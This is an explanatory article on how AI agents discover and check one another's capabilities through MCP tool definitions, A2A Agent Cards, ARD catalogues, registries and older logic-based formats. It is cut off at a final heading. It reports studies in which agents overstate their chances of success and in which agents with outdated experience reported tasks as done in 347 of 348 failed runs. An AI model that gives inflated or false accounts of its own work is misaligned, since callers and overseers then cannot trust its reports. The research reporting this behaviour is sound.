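# How AI agents discover one another's capabilities: capability descriptions and their verification

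## What does it mean for one AI agent to discover what another can do?

Capability discovery is the process by which an AI agent finds a tool or another agent that can do a task and decides whether to delegate it. The problem predates language models. In 1980, Reid Smith published the Contract Net Protocol, in which one program announces a task and others bid for it. Mittal (2026) notes in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that researchers in this tradition largely assumed that programs cooperated and that their advertisements were true and stayed true. That assumption is easier to defend when one team writes all the programs, but agents now call tools and other agents that strangers wrote and that nobody on the calling side can inspect.

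An agent here means a program built around a language model that pursues a task by taking steps, such as calling tools or other agents. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, distinguish agents, in which the model chooses the steps as it goes, from fixed workflows, in which a programmer sets them beforehand. The code, prompts and tools around the model make up its scaffold. A tool is a single function that an agent can call, such as a search or a file operation. The agent looking for help is the caller, and the agent, tool or operator offering it is the provider. An agent can be both in the same job if it takes on work and passes part of it along. A capability description is the text and structured data in which a provider states what it can do and how to call it.

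Two open standards come up often. The AI company Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an agent list and call the tools that a server offers. In April 2025, Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), and in August 2026 the project joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several of the many other protocols, including one solely for discovery written by people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. She observes that whoever controls how callers find services also influences which services they find.

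An MCP tool call takes two exchanges. The caller's software first sends a tools/list request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. Once the model has picked a tool, the software sends a tools/call request with the tool's name and the arguments. In the current specification's example, from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool is get_weather, the argument is New York, and the result is a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies.

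Handing over an A2A task resembles commissioning work. The caller fetches the provider's Agent Card, a JSON file with its name, skills, address and access rules, and sends it a request in a message. The provider then usually opens a task, which passes through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and returns the result as an artifact. Ghumare stresses that the provider stays opaque throughout. The caller sees the card, the task and its states, but never the model, tools, memory or plan behind them.

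The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, because tools generally behave more predictably than agents. It also says that an agent could offer one of its skills through MCP as if it were a tool. The format alone therefore does not show whether a plain function or a language model will produce the answer.

### Five steps and a contract

In Mittal's main example, which is invented, a planning agent is putting together a contract review. It splits up the job and needs another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses.

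Discovery has five steps. A provider publishes a description that lists clause summaries as a skill. The planner finds it, in this case through a registry, a service that stores capability descriptions and makes them searchable. The planner then matches the description to the task, checks the claim, and calls the provider.

Mittal's planner never does the checking. The provider accepts the task and a few seconds later returns a well-organised summary, which the planner adds to the final document. The summary is wrong because the provider runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track which party indemnifies which. There was no error message, timeout or malformed reply. If the exchange had run over A2A, the task could still have ended in the state "completed", since a provider can finish a job and get it wrong.

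*Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead places the check at the point when a capability is announced, before anyone searches for it. The check can use standard benchmarks, trials in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or endorsements from other agents. One check at publication can serve every later caller, but the examiner has never seen this contract. A check just before the call can use clauses similar to the ones in this contract, but every caller has to run its own. MCP and A2A leave verification to the parties. According to Mittal, neither an MCP tool definition nor an Agent Card has a place to record how often a call succeeds. The MCP specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on its behaviour) as untrusted unless they trust the server.

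### Who, whether allowed, whether able, how reliably

"Checking a provider" can mean finding out who the provider is, what it has permission to do, whether it can do the task at all, or how reliably it does the task on the kind of input the caller has. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

Suppose the planner confirms that the summarising agent belongs to a large legal software firm. The planner now has someone to hold responsible, but the firm may still run this particular service on the cheap model. Conversely, an anonymous agent might get every indemnification clause right, and the planner still wouldn't know who owns it.

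Permission determines what an agent may access. The planner's operator can let the agent open a confidential contract, but that won't help the agent understand it, and a far better summariser may lack clearance for the file. A tool list in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can reflect permission as well as capability, because a server may vary the list with the caller's authorisation. The list may therefore omit tools that work well for callers with wider access, and a tool's presence on it means that this caller may call the tool but isn't evidence that the tool works well.

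One correct summary shows that an agent can do the work, but not how often it will. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a benchmark of general assistant tasks and another of simulated customer service, repeating each task five times. For each task they took the share of successful runs, p, computed (2p − 1)², and averaged the results. An agent that succeeds all five times or fails all five times scores 1 on that task, while one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The score therefore measures consistency separately from ability. Consistency was low across all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, far less than accuracy did. The customer service benchmark had only 26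 usable tasks and each benchmark used a single scaffold, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any individual score.

This difference matters in practice for the contract review. If a contract has five indemnification clauses, the agent needs to get all five right. An agent that gets a clause right nine times in ten, with independent errors, will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times.

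If a planner asks a provider how good it is, the answer may be too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated the chance that an agent running on the same model would solve, or had solved, each of 100 difficult programming tasks. When reviewing finished work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average, while the true rate was 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% against a true 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) also found every tested model overconfident, though most predicted their own successes better than chance.

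Those models are about a year old, and Rabanser and colleagues found that more recent ones are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. On the general assistant tasks, however, the models had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest had become worse. The planner needs this ability more than it needs calibration, because an agent that reports 70% confidence for every contract and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the planner decide which summaries to reread.

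### Why an agent's capability is hard to state

An ordinary program function is easy to describe accurately. "Returns the list in ascending order" is true for every valid list unless the function has a bug, and it stays true until someone edits the code. Mittal formalizes how agents differ. Let a be what a provider advertises, which in current protocols amounts to a yes or no for each skill. Let r(x) be the probability that the provider's result is correct on an input with features x, such as length or subject. The caller observes a but not r(x), and Mittal uses this gap to build an economic argument about dishonest advertising.

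Since r(x) is a probability, errors accumulate when agents pass work along. The planner might ask one agent to extract the contract's obligations. That agent might ask a second to summarise clauses, and the second might ask a third to resolve cross-references. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right about 61% of the time, even when all three list their skills in good faith. Mittal concedes that independence is an idealisation, because agents that share training data tend to fail on the same inputs.

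The x in r(x) can be much more specific than a skill label. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports very large differences in performance between prediction tasks defined on the same dataset, which broad subject expertise did not explain. It concludes that anyone validating a model must test it on the individual task. The experiments did not cover legal summaries, but if those vary in the same way, an agent's good summaries of termination clauses are weak evidence about how well it summarizes indemnification clauses. A provider's reliability also depends partly on how the caller phrases the request. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each instruction and found that many models were sensitive to the wording, though the latest ones were generally less so.

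An agent's capabilities depend on its scaffold as well as its model, so a description that names only the model is incomplete. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares agents on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in reproducing published research, and finds that different scaffolds around the same model solve different tasks. Scaffolds that diagnosed the root cause of a problem and applied a targeted fix succeeded in 95.2% of 269 cases, while those that abandoned the original code and rewrote it succeeded in 67.8% of 59. Codex CLI used the targeted fix 82% of the time, compared with 49% for CORE-Agent. Rewrites may be more common on harder tasks, which could explain some of the difference in success.

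A provider's capabilities can also drift, changing while its description stays the same. Companies that host models update the weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address at which customers reach them. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), systems that depend on these models can then become less accurate, refuse requests that used to go through, or produce broken output formats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5, accessed through its programming interface, showed roughly ten times more negative behaviours than positive ones. In October, on the same 14 prompts, positive behaviours outnumbered negative ones by about the same ratio. This shows that a model's behaviour can change greatly under the same name. It does not show that skill at tasks like clause summaries changes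 as much, because the study compared conversational behaviour and used a language model to grade it.

Plain tools change without notice as well, and *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope. In one trial, a calendar service renamed a field from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old version wrote "attendees" again, although the current definition it had been given listed "guests". The service accepted the call and stored an event with no participants. Across six models, agents new to the task succeeded in 88–100% of runs when the documentation was complete. Agents whose experience predated the change succeeded in 26–49%, and in 347 of their 348 failed runs they reported the job as done. Experienced agents checked the documentation before their first attempt in at most 6% of runs.

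A planner that got good summaries from the same provider last month is in a similar position. Xu and colleagues' agents could have found the change by reading the complete documentation, but rereading the Agent Card may not help the planner, because an operator can replace the model behind a summarising agent without changing the card.

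## What does a capability description contain?

The Agent Card is a short file that mostly describes how to reach the agent and how to format the work sent to it. A few lines of free text describe what the agent can do. Other formats have a similar split. The caller's software detects wrong connection details because the call fails, but a false claim about ability causes no error.

### The A2A Agent Card

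The summarising agent in Mittal's contract review might publish the card below, which follows the version 1.0 field definitions in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. The agent is imaginary, and its address lacks the usual https prefix.

```json
{
  "name": "Clause Summariser",
  "description": "Summarises clauses in commercial contracts.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
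    {
      "url": "clauses.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "key": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {
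      "id": "indemnity-summary",
      "name": "Indemnification summary",
      "description": "Summarises indemnification clauses and states which party indemnifies which.",
      "tags": ["contracts", "legal", "indemnification"],
      "examples": ["Summarise the indemnification clauses in this supply agreement."]
    }
  ]
}
```

The operator writes the agent's name, description and version. The version is that of the agent, not the protocol or the underlying model, and the operator decides when to change it. The operator also fills in "supportedInterfaces", which lists the addresses that accept requests in order of preference. Each address has a transport (the technical form that messages take) and a protocol version. Ghumare shows a sample card that lists the same agent six times, for three transports and two protocol versions, so that older callers can still connect.

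Despite its name, the "capabilities" field covers optional protocol features, not the agent's skill at its work. Examples include streaming partial results and sending the caller a push notification when a long job ends. If an agent's card doesn't declare push notifications, the agent must answer any request for them with a specific error.

The security schemes show how callers must identify themselves, here with a key in a request header. Callers obtain the key separately. An agent can also keep a longer card for callers that have identified themselves, so the public card may omit some skills. A card is valid even if it doesn't include the operator's organisation and website or a digital signature, which would let a caller detect tampering.

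Each skill needs an id, a name, a description and at least one tag. Example requests are optional. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference page with the same definitions, describes skills as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at". The card has no more specific statement about reliability, and "likely" could mean 60% or 99%. Ghumare points out that agents read the skills when deciding where to send work, so the examples are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

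A skill can also list the file types it accepts and returns, but it has no schema for the request itself. In the example, the planner can tell that it may send a PDF, but not whether it must also specify which country's law governs the contract. It may find out only when the task enters the "input required" state.

Software can at least check that a card has the right fields. This is useful because even the specification's sample card contains an error: it lists access requirements under "security", while the field table calls them "securityRequirements". A2A Protocol advises software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so a client built from the table would miss the requirements in the sample. A validator could catch that error, but it couldn't detect that a summariser's model is unable to track who indemnifies whom when its card says it can.

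### MCP tool definitions and their hints

An MCP tool definition is stricter about the request. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol plans the next release for 30 March 2027. If the operator offered the same skill as an MCP tool, the definition could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "summarise_indemnity",
  "description": "Summarise an indemnification clause",
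  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "clause": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["clause"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "indemnifier": { "type": "string" },
      "indemnified": { "type": "string" },
      "summary": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["indemnifier", "indemnified", "summary"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
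}
```

A tool's name needs to be unique only within its own server, so software that combines tools from several servers needs a way to distinguish two tools that are both called "search". The description is free text. The input schema uses a standard notation called JSON Schema to list the tool's arguments, their types, and which are required. The output schema is optional, but if a server provides one, Model Context Protocol requires the server's results to match it and recommends that clients check them.

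That check covers only the answer's form. If the summariser swaps the two parties, its answer still has three strings under the right names, so it passes. One of the specification's weather examples has the same weakness. Its output schema requires the temperature to be a number but states the unit, Celsius, only in a free-text note, so a server that returned Fahrenheit would also pass.

The annotations are optional hints about side effects:

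| Hint | What it means when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, such as web pages | True |

By default, a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call twice and reaches the outside world.

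MCP's developers disagreed about whether such hints were worth having. According to a blog post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. Under the specification's compromise, clients distrust the hints by default, but each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server.

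This works reasonably well for a company that runs its own servers, where a client can safely skip the confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only. It does little for a caller using servers run by strangers, because a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The blog post recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever a guarantee matters.

None of the four hints describes how well a tool does its job. A summariser that changes nothing and is safe to call twice may still misidentify the parties. In March 2026 the project had five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Their titles mention trust, sensitivity, governance, secrets and unsafe output, but not accuracy.

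### Categories, evaluations and sample queries

With free text, one operator may write "clause summaries" and another "contract risk analysis" for the same service. The Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF) reduces this variation by having publishers pick an agent's skills and subject areas from a fixed hierarchy of categories. An OASF record also has the usual name, version and description. It can carry an A2A card or the details of an MCP server too, so publishers needn't choose between the formats. OASF comes from AGNTCY, an agent-infrastructure project that Cisco started and later gave to the Linux Foundation.

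Fixed categories make it easy to filter for every agent that claims to summarise text. They are also coarse, since a summarisation category doesn't distinguish an agent that summarises indemnification clauses from one that summarises termination clauses.

The Agent Description Protocol, a draft from the open-source Agent Network Protocol project, distinguishes two kinds of interface for calling an agent. A natural-language interface accepts ordinary prose, while a structured interface takes typed fields, as an MCP tool does. A hotel's agent might answer questions through the natural-language interface and take bookings through the structured one. The caller learns how to format its request but not what will process it, since a language model can also handle typed fields.

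AgentFacts, the format of the NANDA project at the MIT Media Lab, records more about quality than the other formats do. Its 2025 schema has an evaluations section, which includes a performance score, recent availability, the date of the last audit and the auditor's identity, and a certification section, which includes an expiry date. Raskar and colleagues, who proposed the format in *Beyond DNS* (2025), want independent parties to sign such claims as credentials. AgentFacts shows that an ordinary description file can hold evidence and expiry dates. However, its performance score covers the whole agent, and the planner needs to know how well an agent performs one skill on one type of clause.

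Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) wraps other formats. An ARD entry links to an A2A card, an MCP server or another resource, or contains the whole document, and adds information that helps callers find it. The current version, 0.91 of August 2026, is still a proposal. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) gives a full table of fields for version 0.5, published in May. Every entry needs an identifier built on the publisher's domain name, a display name, a type, and either a link or the document itself. Publishers can add a description, tags, a list of capabilities, a version, a last-update date and a trust section. The examples in the trust section are mainly security and privacy compliance documents, such as a SOC 2 report, and none measures how well an agent does its job.

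ARD's most distinctive field is "representativeQueries", where the publisher lists two to five sample requests for search services to match against. For the summariser, these might be "who indemnifies whom in this lease?" and "explain the hold-harmless clause in this supply agreement". In *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*, Buytaert describes publishing an entry for his website's search function in less than an hour, since it could point to an existing description of the interface. His sample queries include "Find writing about digital sovereignty". Like the examples on an Agent Card, sample queries show which requests the publisher wants to receive, but an agent that handles those requests badly can list the same queries.

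Bu, Guha and Smith's *ARD Specification* (2026) restates the entry in JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which each field name refers to a published definition. Entries written for earlier versions remain valid. Publishers can now use terms from other vocabularies, which could include one for test results. A search service indexes the terms it recognises and keeps the rest without indexing them, so a new term for accuracy would not affect searches until the services adopted it.

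### Descriptions written in logic

JSON-LD comes from the Semantic Web, a research programme that aimed to make the web's content readable by machines. Some of its researchers wanted to go further and state in logic what a service does, so that a program could deduce whether the service was suitable.

OWL-S, a 2004 submission to the web's main standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. A precondition must hold before the call, and an effect is a change the call makes in the world. An online bookshop might take a title and a card number as inputs and return a receipt as output. The precondition is that the card is valid, and the effects are that the buyer owns the book and has less money. Each term comes from an ontology, a shared vocabulary that defines concepts and their relations, so software can work out,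 for example, that every novel is a book.

Katia Sycara and colleagues had published a related language, LARKS, in 2002. It was designed for matchmakers, programs that compare providers' advertisements with callers' requests. A LARKS description gives the types of the inputs and outputs and the logical constraints on them. Let I<sub>C</sub> be what the caller guarantees about its input and O<sub>C</sub> what it needs to be true of the output. Let I<sub>P</sub> be what the provider requires of the input and O<sub>P</sub> what it guarantees about the output. The provider is suitable if

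I<sub>C</sub> ⇒ I<sub>P</sub> and O<sub>P</sub> ⇒ O<sub>C</sub>.

The provider must accept everything the caller might send and return at least what the caller needs. Suppose the planner has an English supply agreement and needs each indemnifying party paired with the party it protects. A provider that accepts any English contract and returns those pairs along with clause numbers meets both conditions. A provider that accepts only leases can't take the agreement, and one that returns only a list of parties leaves out the pairings.

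No program can decide such implications for every pair of logical formulas, so Sycara and colleagues used a weaker test that always finishes. They also gave LARKS a slot for plain text, and their matchmaker could compare wording to narrow the candidates before applying the logical test.

Language models make much of this machinery unnecessary for matching. A model can recognise that "hold harmless" and "indemnify" concern similar duties without an ontology that links them, and an operator can write a usable description in minutes. But the caller gets a less precise description. The planner can't deduce from "summarises indemnification clauses" that the answer will name both parties. If the answer leaves one out, the operator can fairly reply that it never promised to include both. A LARKS description would have specified in advance whether the answer must name both, so a tester would have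 known exactly what to check.

The rule above only compares one description with another, so it can't show that a provider keeps its promise. The operator of the cheap summariser could publish a description that satisfies the planner's request perfectly, even if the summariser doesn't meet it. Logical guarantees are also awkward for language models, because a guarantee either holds or doesn't. The summariser's operator might honestly want to claim that it gets the parties right nine times in ten. OWL-S left room for a quality rating, but its core description had no standard way to express that claim.

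Few people used OWL-S. Mittal gives the common explanation that such languages demanded too much formality. This is plausible, since an author had to learn a logical notation and find or write an ontology before describing even a simple service. But simpler alternatives also fared badly. In 2007 the W3C standardised SAWSDL, which only added links from existing service descriptions to concepts in an ontology. When Klusch and Zhing searched the public web for semantic service descriptions in 2008, including ones in SAWSDL, they found few outside research test collections. The UDDI standard's public directories required no logic, but IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed theirs in 2006.

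These cases suggest that lack of demand mattered at least as much as the difficulty. Programmers at the time generally picked a service by hand, read its documentation and wrote code for it. A logical description helps a program that chooses services for itself, and few such programs existed.

In MCP, a more recent system, every tool has an input schema written in a formal notation, JSON Schema, because callers need the schema to form a request. The behaviour hints are far easier to write, being four yes-or-no values, but according to a Model Context Protocol blog post, many servers omit them. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by these values. Developers seem willing to write formal descriptions when other software uses them immediately. An input schema is still much easier to write than a set of preconditions and effects, so formality probably did hold OWL-S back, but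 it doesn't explain the whole failure.

### What the formats leave out

Mittal checks MCP tools, A2A Agent Cards and function calling (the older method of giving a model a list of functions) for six kinds of information. According to him, all three include how to call the provider, but none includes the other five kinds. The table below compares his categories with the current MCP and A2A specifications.

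| Mittal's category | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation schema | Typed arguments | Address and file types, but no typed arguments |
| Reliability | No field | No field, only "likely to succeed" in the definition of a skill |
| Context-dependence | No field, though a schema can restrict the input | No field, though a skill can restrict file types |
| Provenance (evidence for the claim) | No field | No field, though a card can link to documentation |
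| Freshness | Storage time for the tool list | Agent version and web caching rules |
| Trust signal | None in the tool definition | Optional signature |

Mittal is right about the main gaps. Neither format has a standard field for the success rate, the inputs that lower performance, the evidence behind a claim or the claim's expiry date. He overstates A2A's support for invocation, since a card doesn't specify arguments. He is slightly too harsh on trust, because a signed card does give the caller a signal about the card's origin, though not about the agent's competence.

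An MCP server can state how long clients may keep a copy of its tool list (five minutes in the specification's example). A client that follows this rule will have an up-to-date copy of what the operator wrote, but that description may be out of date if the model has changed since.

Mittal also sketches a better description of the summariser. It gives a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark, with the benchmark's size and date, a warning that accuracy falls beyond roughly 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 English words), the version of the underlying system, and a validity of 30 days. A2A cards can hold such data in an extension, an optional block that the operator declares under "capabilities". Here is how it might look, with Mittal's figures and an invented test:

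```json
"extensions": [
  {
    "uri": "urn:example:measured-reliability:v1",
    "required": false,
    "params": {
      "skill": "indemnity-summary",
      "success": "both parties to the clause identified correctly",
      "successRate": 0.91,
      "test": "Example Indemnity Set, 400 clauses",
      "testedOn": "2026-11-20",
      "knownLimit": "accuracy falls above about 8,000 tokens",
      "backend": "v3.2",
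      "validUntil": "2026-12-20"
    }
  }
]
```

The "success" line is not in Mittal's list, but the success rate means little without it. Here the rate applies to single clauses. The rate for whole contracts with several clauses would be lower, and an operator could truthfully publish either figure.

The size of the test also matters. If an agent scores 91% on 400 clauses, random variation alone gives a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points either way. With 100 clauses, the margin is almost six points. Even the larger test supports a claim only about clauses like those tested, and because of the known limit, the planner should not apply the figure to a very long contract.

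The planner would still be reading the operator's own account of its agent, so Mittal considers the evidence the most important part of the description. Anyone can enter a number such as 0.91, but if the description names a public test, a caller can rerun it and compare the results.

Mittal proposes putting the new information beside each skill on an A2A card and among the annotations of an MCP tool, but neither place suits it well. An A2A skill has no slot for additional data, so the extension above has to refer to the skill by its id. For MCP, Model Context Protocol's blog post suggests that a new annotation should stay useful even if some servers get it wrong, and that anything valuable only when true belongs elsewhere. A success rate fails this test because a caller that believed an inflated figure would pick a worse provider.

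MCP tools also have a "_meta" field in which operators can put their own data, but the same post notes that off-the-shelf clients won't read keys they don't recognize. An A2A client can likewise ignore an extension that the card marks as optional. Operators who want to publish measured reliability today would therefore have to pay for the tests before most callers could use the results. People who wrote OWL-S descriptions were in much the same position.

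## How does an agent find the descriptions, and how many are there?

A planner that has the summariser's domain can fetch its Agent Card from a fixed address. But usually a planner has only the task, such as "summarise the indemnification clauses", and needs a list of providers that can do it. Each current system either looks up a provider the caller can already name or searches by task.

### Looking up a provider by name

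A2A's basic method puts the card at a well-known address, a path that has the same meaning on every website. The caller adds /.well-known/agent-card.json to the provider's domain and fetches the card from that address. The provider doesn't need anyone's approval to publish a card. Because the provider hosts the file, callers get any edit the next time they fetch it, and only someone who controls the website can change it.

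The weakness is that the caller must already know the domain. Buytaert gives the example of an agent asked what people have written about the future of Drupal, the web publishing software. It will probably search Google and may not check his site, however good the description he publishes there.

The card's path has also changed, because version 0.3 of A2A renamed the file, which early versions called agent.json. In July 2026, Kin Lane requested both paths from every host in APIs.io, a catalogue he runs of companies that offer programming interfaces (APIs) to outside developers. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports that 15 of the 65 providers with a card still had it at the old path, which a client that follows the current specification never requests.

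The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as clauses.example into network addresses, can also point to descriptions. In the version of ARD that Bu and colleagues published in May, the caller looks up a DNS record under an agreed label, such as _catalog._agents followed by the provider's domain. The record gives the address of the provider's catalogue, which can be on any host. A different label leads to a search service. Computers cache DNS answers, so lookups are fast and use few resources.

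But a DNS lookup also starts from a known domain, and it fails unless the publisher and caller use the same label. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), a survey from Lane's research site, reports that ARD's specification and publishing guide differed on the labels. The survey checked all four labels and found no records. It nearly counted one by mistake because some domains return a record for any label, including one Lane made up. The Agent Name Service, a separate proposal, adds certificates to DNS-style names.

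The NANDA Index, which Raskar and colleagues proposed along with the AgentFacts format, holds only a small signed record for each agent, with a link to the full AgentFacts document. The caller looks up the agent's name, checks the record's signature, follows the link, and gets the agent's current address from the document. An operator can then change the agent's skills or address without updating the index, so the index can stay small and callers can cache its records for a long time. A third party can also host the document, which keeps the provider from seeing who reads it. This design requires an extra fetch, and if the link breaks, the index still returns a correctly signed record but the caller can't reach the document. Because the index maps names to documents, a planner that has a task but no agent name also needs a search service.

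### Searching by task

A registry collects descriptions in one place. In the MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, a publisher first proves that it controls a GitHub account or a domain. It then uploads a short file with the server's name, description and version, and where to download or reach it. The registry checks that the publisher may use the name but doesn't test the server. Other registries copy these entries and can add their own ratings or security scans. A client searches one of the registries, connects to the server it picks, and gets the tool definitions from that server through a tools/list request.

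Companies also run private registries. GitHub's agent finder lets the Copilot coding assistant search either a public catalogue that GitHub curates or a company's own registry, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*. Google offers an Agent Registry that can also fix which version of a tool a company's agents use and restrict where they may connect. Such a registry is the easiest place to vet providers or remove a bad one. But callers that rely on the registry lose a provider if the operator rejects it, overlooks it or lets its entry go stale, and they lose every provider if the registry goes down. Some projects keep the registry on a blockchain so that no single operator can delete an entry.

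A distributed hash table (DHT) spreads the directory over many computers, none of which holds all of it. A hash function turns each key into a number, and the number determines which computers store the record. The proposed agent:// scheme uses capabilities as keys. Each agent's name contains a trust root (the organisation that vouches for it), a capability path and a unique identifier. The summariser's path might be legal/summarise/indemnity. Its operator's software hashes the trust root and path together and sends the agent's details to the computers responsible for the resulting number. A caller that hashes the same root and path reaches the same computers after asking a few others. In the usual DHT design, doubling the size of the network adds about one step to a lookup.

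Hashing needs an exact match, however. A caller that searches for legal/summarize won't find an agent listed under legal/summarise, because the two hashes are unrelated. Publishers and callers therefore have to agree on a vocabulary, as they do with OASF's fixed categories, and the caller also has to know which trust roots to search. A DHT also has no owner who can remove bad entries, and whoever runs the computers responsible for a key can withhold its records.

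A DHT can instead run beneath an ordinary search service. AGNTCY (2026) describes its Agent Directory Service as a low-level system that other registries can build on. It stores OASF records and uses a DHT to route requests, while ARD provides the search interface above it.

### One ARD query, from catalogue to call

ARD combines publication on the provider's own domain with search by task. Eleven organisations backed it at its announcement in June 2026, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Salesforce. Suppose the operator of the clause summariser wants to be found this way. It writes a catalogue with one entry and puts it at /.well-known/ai-catalog.json (the address inside again lacks its https prefix):

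```json
{
  "specVersion": "1.0",
  "host": { "displayName": "Clause Tools" },
  "entries": [
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:clauses.example:legal:summariser",
      "displayName": "Clause Summariser",
      "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
      "url": "clauses.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
      "representativeQueries": [
        "who indemnifies whom in this lease?",
        "explain the hold-harmless clause in this supply agreement"
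      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

A registry then has to find the file, so every ARD registry must be able to crawl catalogues, much as a search engine crawls web pages. Besides using the well-known address and DNS, a publisher can point to its catalogue from robots.txt (a file of instructions for web crawlers) or from a link in a web page's header. The registry indexes the entry and can convert its sample queries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close to each other when the texts they represent have similar meanings, so a request can match an entry that is worded differently.

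The planner's software keeps a list of the discovery services that its operator allows. It sends one of them this request:

```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "summarise the indemnification clauses in a supply agreement",
    "filter": { "type": ["application/a2a-agent-card+json"] }
  },
  "federation": "referrals",
  "pageSize": 3
}
```

The filter restricts the search to A2A agents. The registry returns up to three entries, each with a score from 0 to 100 that measures only how well the entry matches the request. The summariser might get 95, for example. Bu and colleagues state that callers must not treat the score as a rating of trust, compliance or safety.

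The developer guide *How to build a client* puts the trust check next. The planner's software takes the domain from the identifier, here clauses.example, and confirms that the identity in the entry's trust section belongs to that domain. It also looks through any compliance documents and verifies the signature. The trust section is optional, though, and the summariser's entry has none, so the planner's operator has to decide whether to use providers without one. If the operator allows it, the software fetches the Agent Card and sends the contract over A2A, without using ARD for the call.

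The summariser passes all of these steps despite running on a cheap model. A complete trust section would not change this, because nothing in it measures how well an agent does its job. The score of 95 came from text that the operator chose, so a better summariser with vaguer sample queries might have scored 80.

The "federation" setting controls whether and how a search extends beyond the first registry. With "none", the registry searches only its own index. With "auto", it also queries other registries and merges the results. With "referrals", it returns its own results plus the addresses of other registries, and the caller decides which to ask. In the specification's example, which uses "referrals", a user wants a flight to Tokyo and an expense report. The company's registry supplies an internal expense agent and refers the caller to a public registry, where the caller finds an agent that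 books flights.

Each registry computes its own scores, so a 95 from one and an 88 from another may not be comparable. In automatic mode the caller also depends on how the first registry merges the lists. Microsoft presents differences between registries as intended, because a company's employees and the general public need different results, and says that "whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set". It compares ARD to DNS, which lets an organisation resolve private and public names through the same service. Both give the operator control over the results, but a DNS lookup has a right answer, while a ranking of summarisers depends on what the registry's operator counts as a good match.

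So far there are few catalogues to federate. API Evangelist requested the catalogue file from 43,834 domains connected with known API companies, of which 37,751 responded by 31 July 2026. Nine companies published one, and four of the nine files passed ARD's conformance tool. Two of the others failed because they used identifiers that begin with "urn:ai", which was correct until ARD's maintainers changed the prefix to "urn:air". Of the eleven organisations listed as contributors to ARD, only Hugging Face and Cisco served a catalogue on any of the 127 domains checked.

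The survey also queried ARD's four reference registries. Every referral they returned led to another index run by the same operator. The public registry in the specification's federation examples did not exist at its stated address. These results date from nine weeks after the draft that the survey tested, which is very early for a web standard, and the proposal has since moved to version 0.91. Publishing a catalogue can work, and *I Shipped Agentic Resource Discovery on This Site* reports that a client discovered the site this way. But a company gains little if no client reads its catalogue, and in July no client queried any of the four registries unless a developer had set it up to do so.

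### Contract Net, FIPA and UDDI

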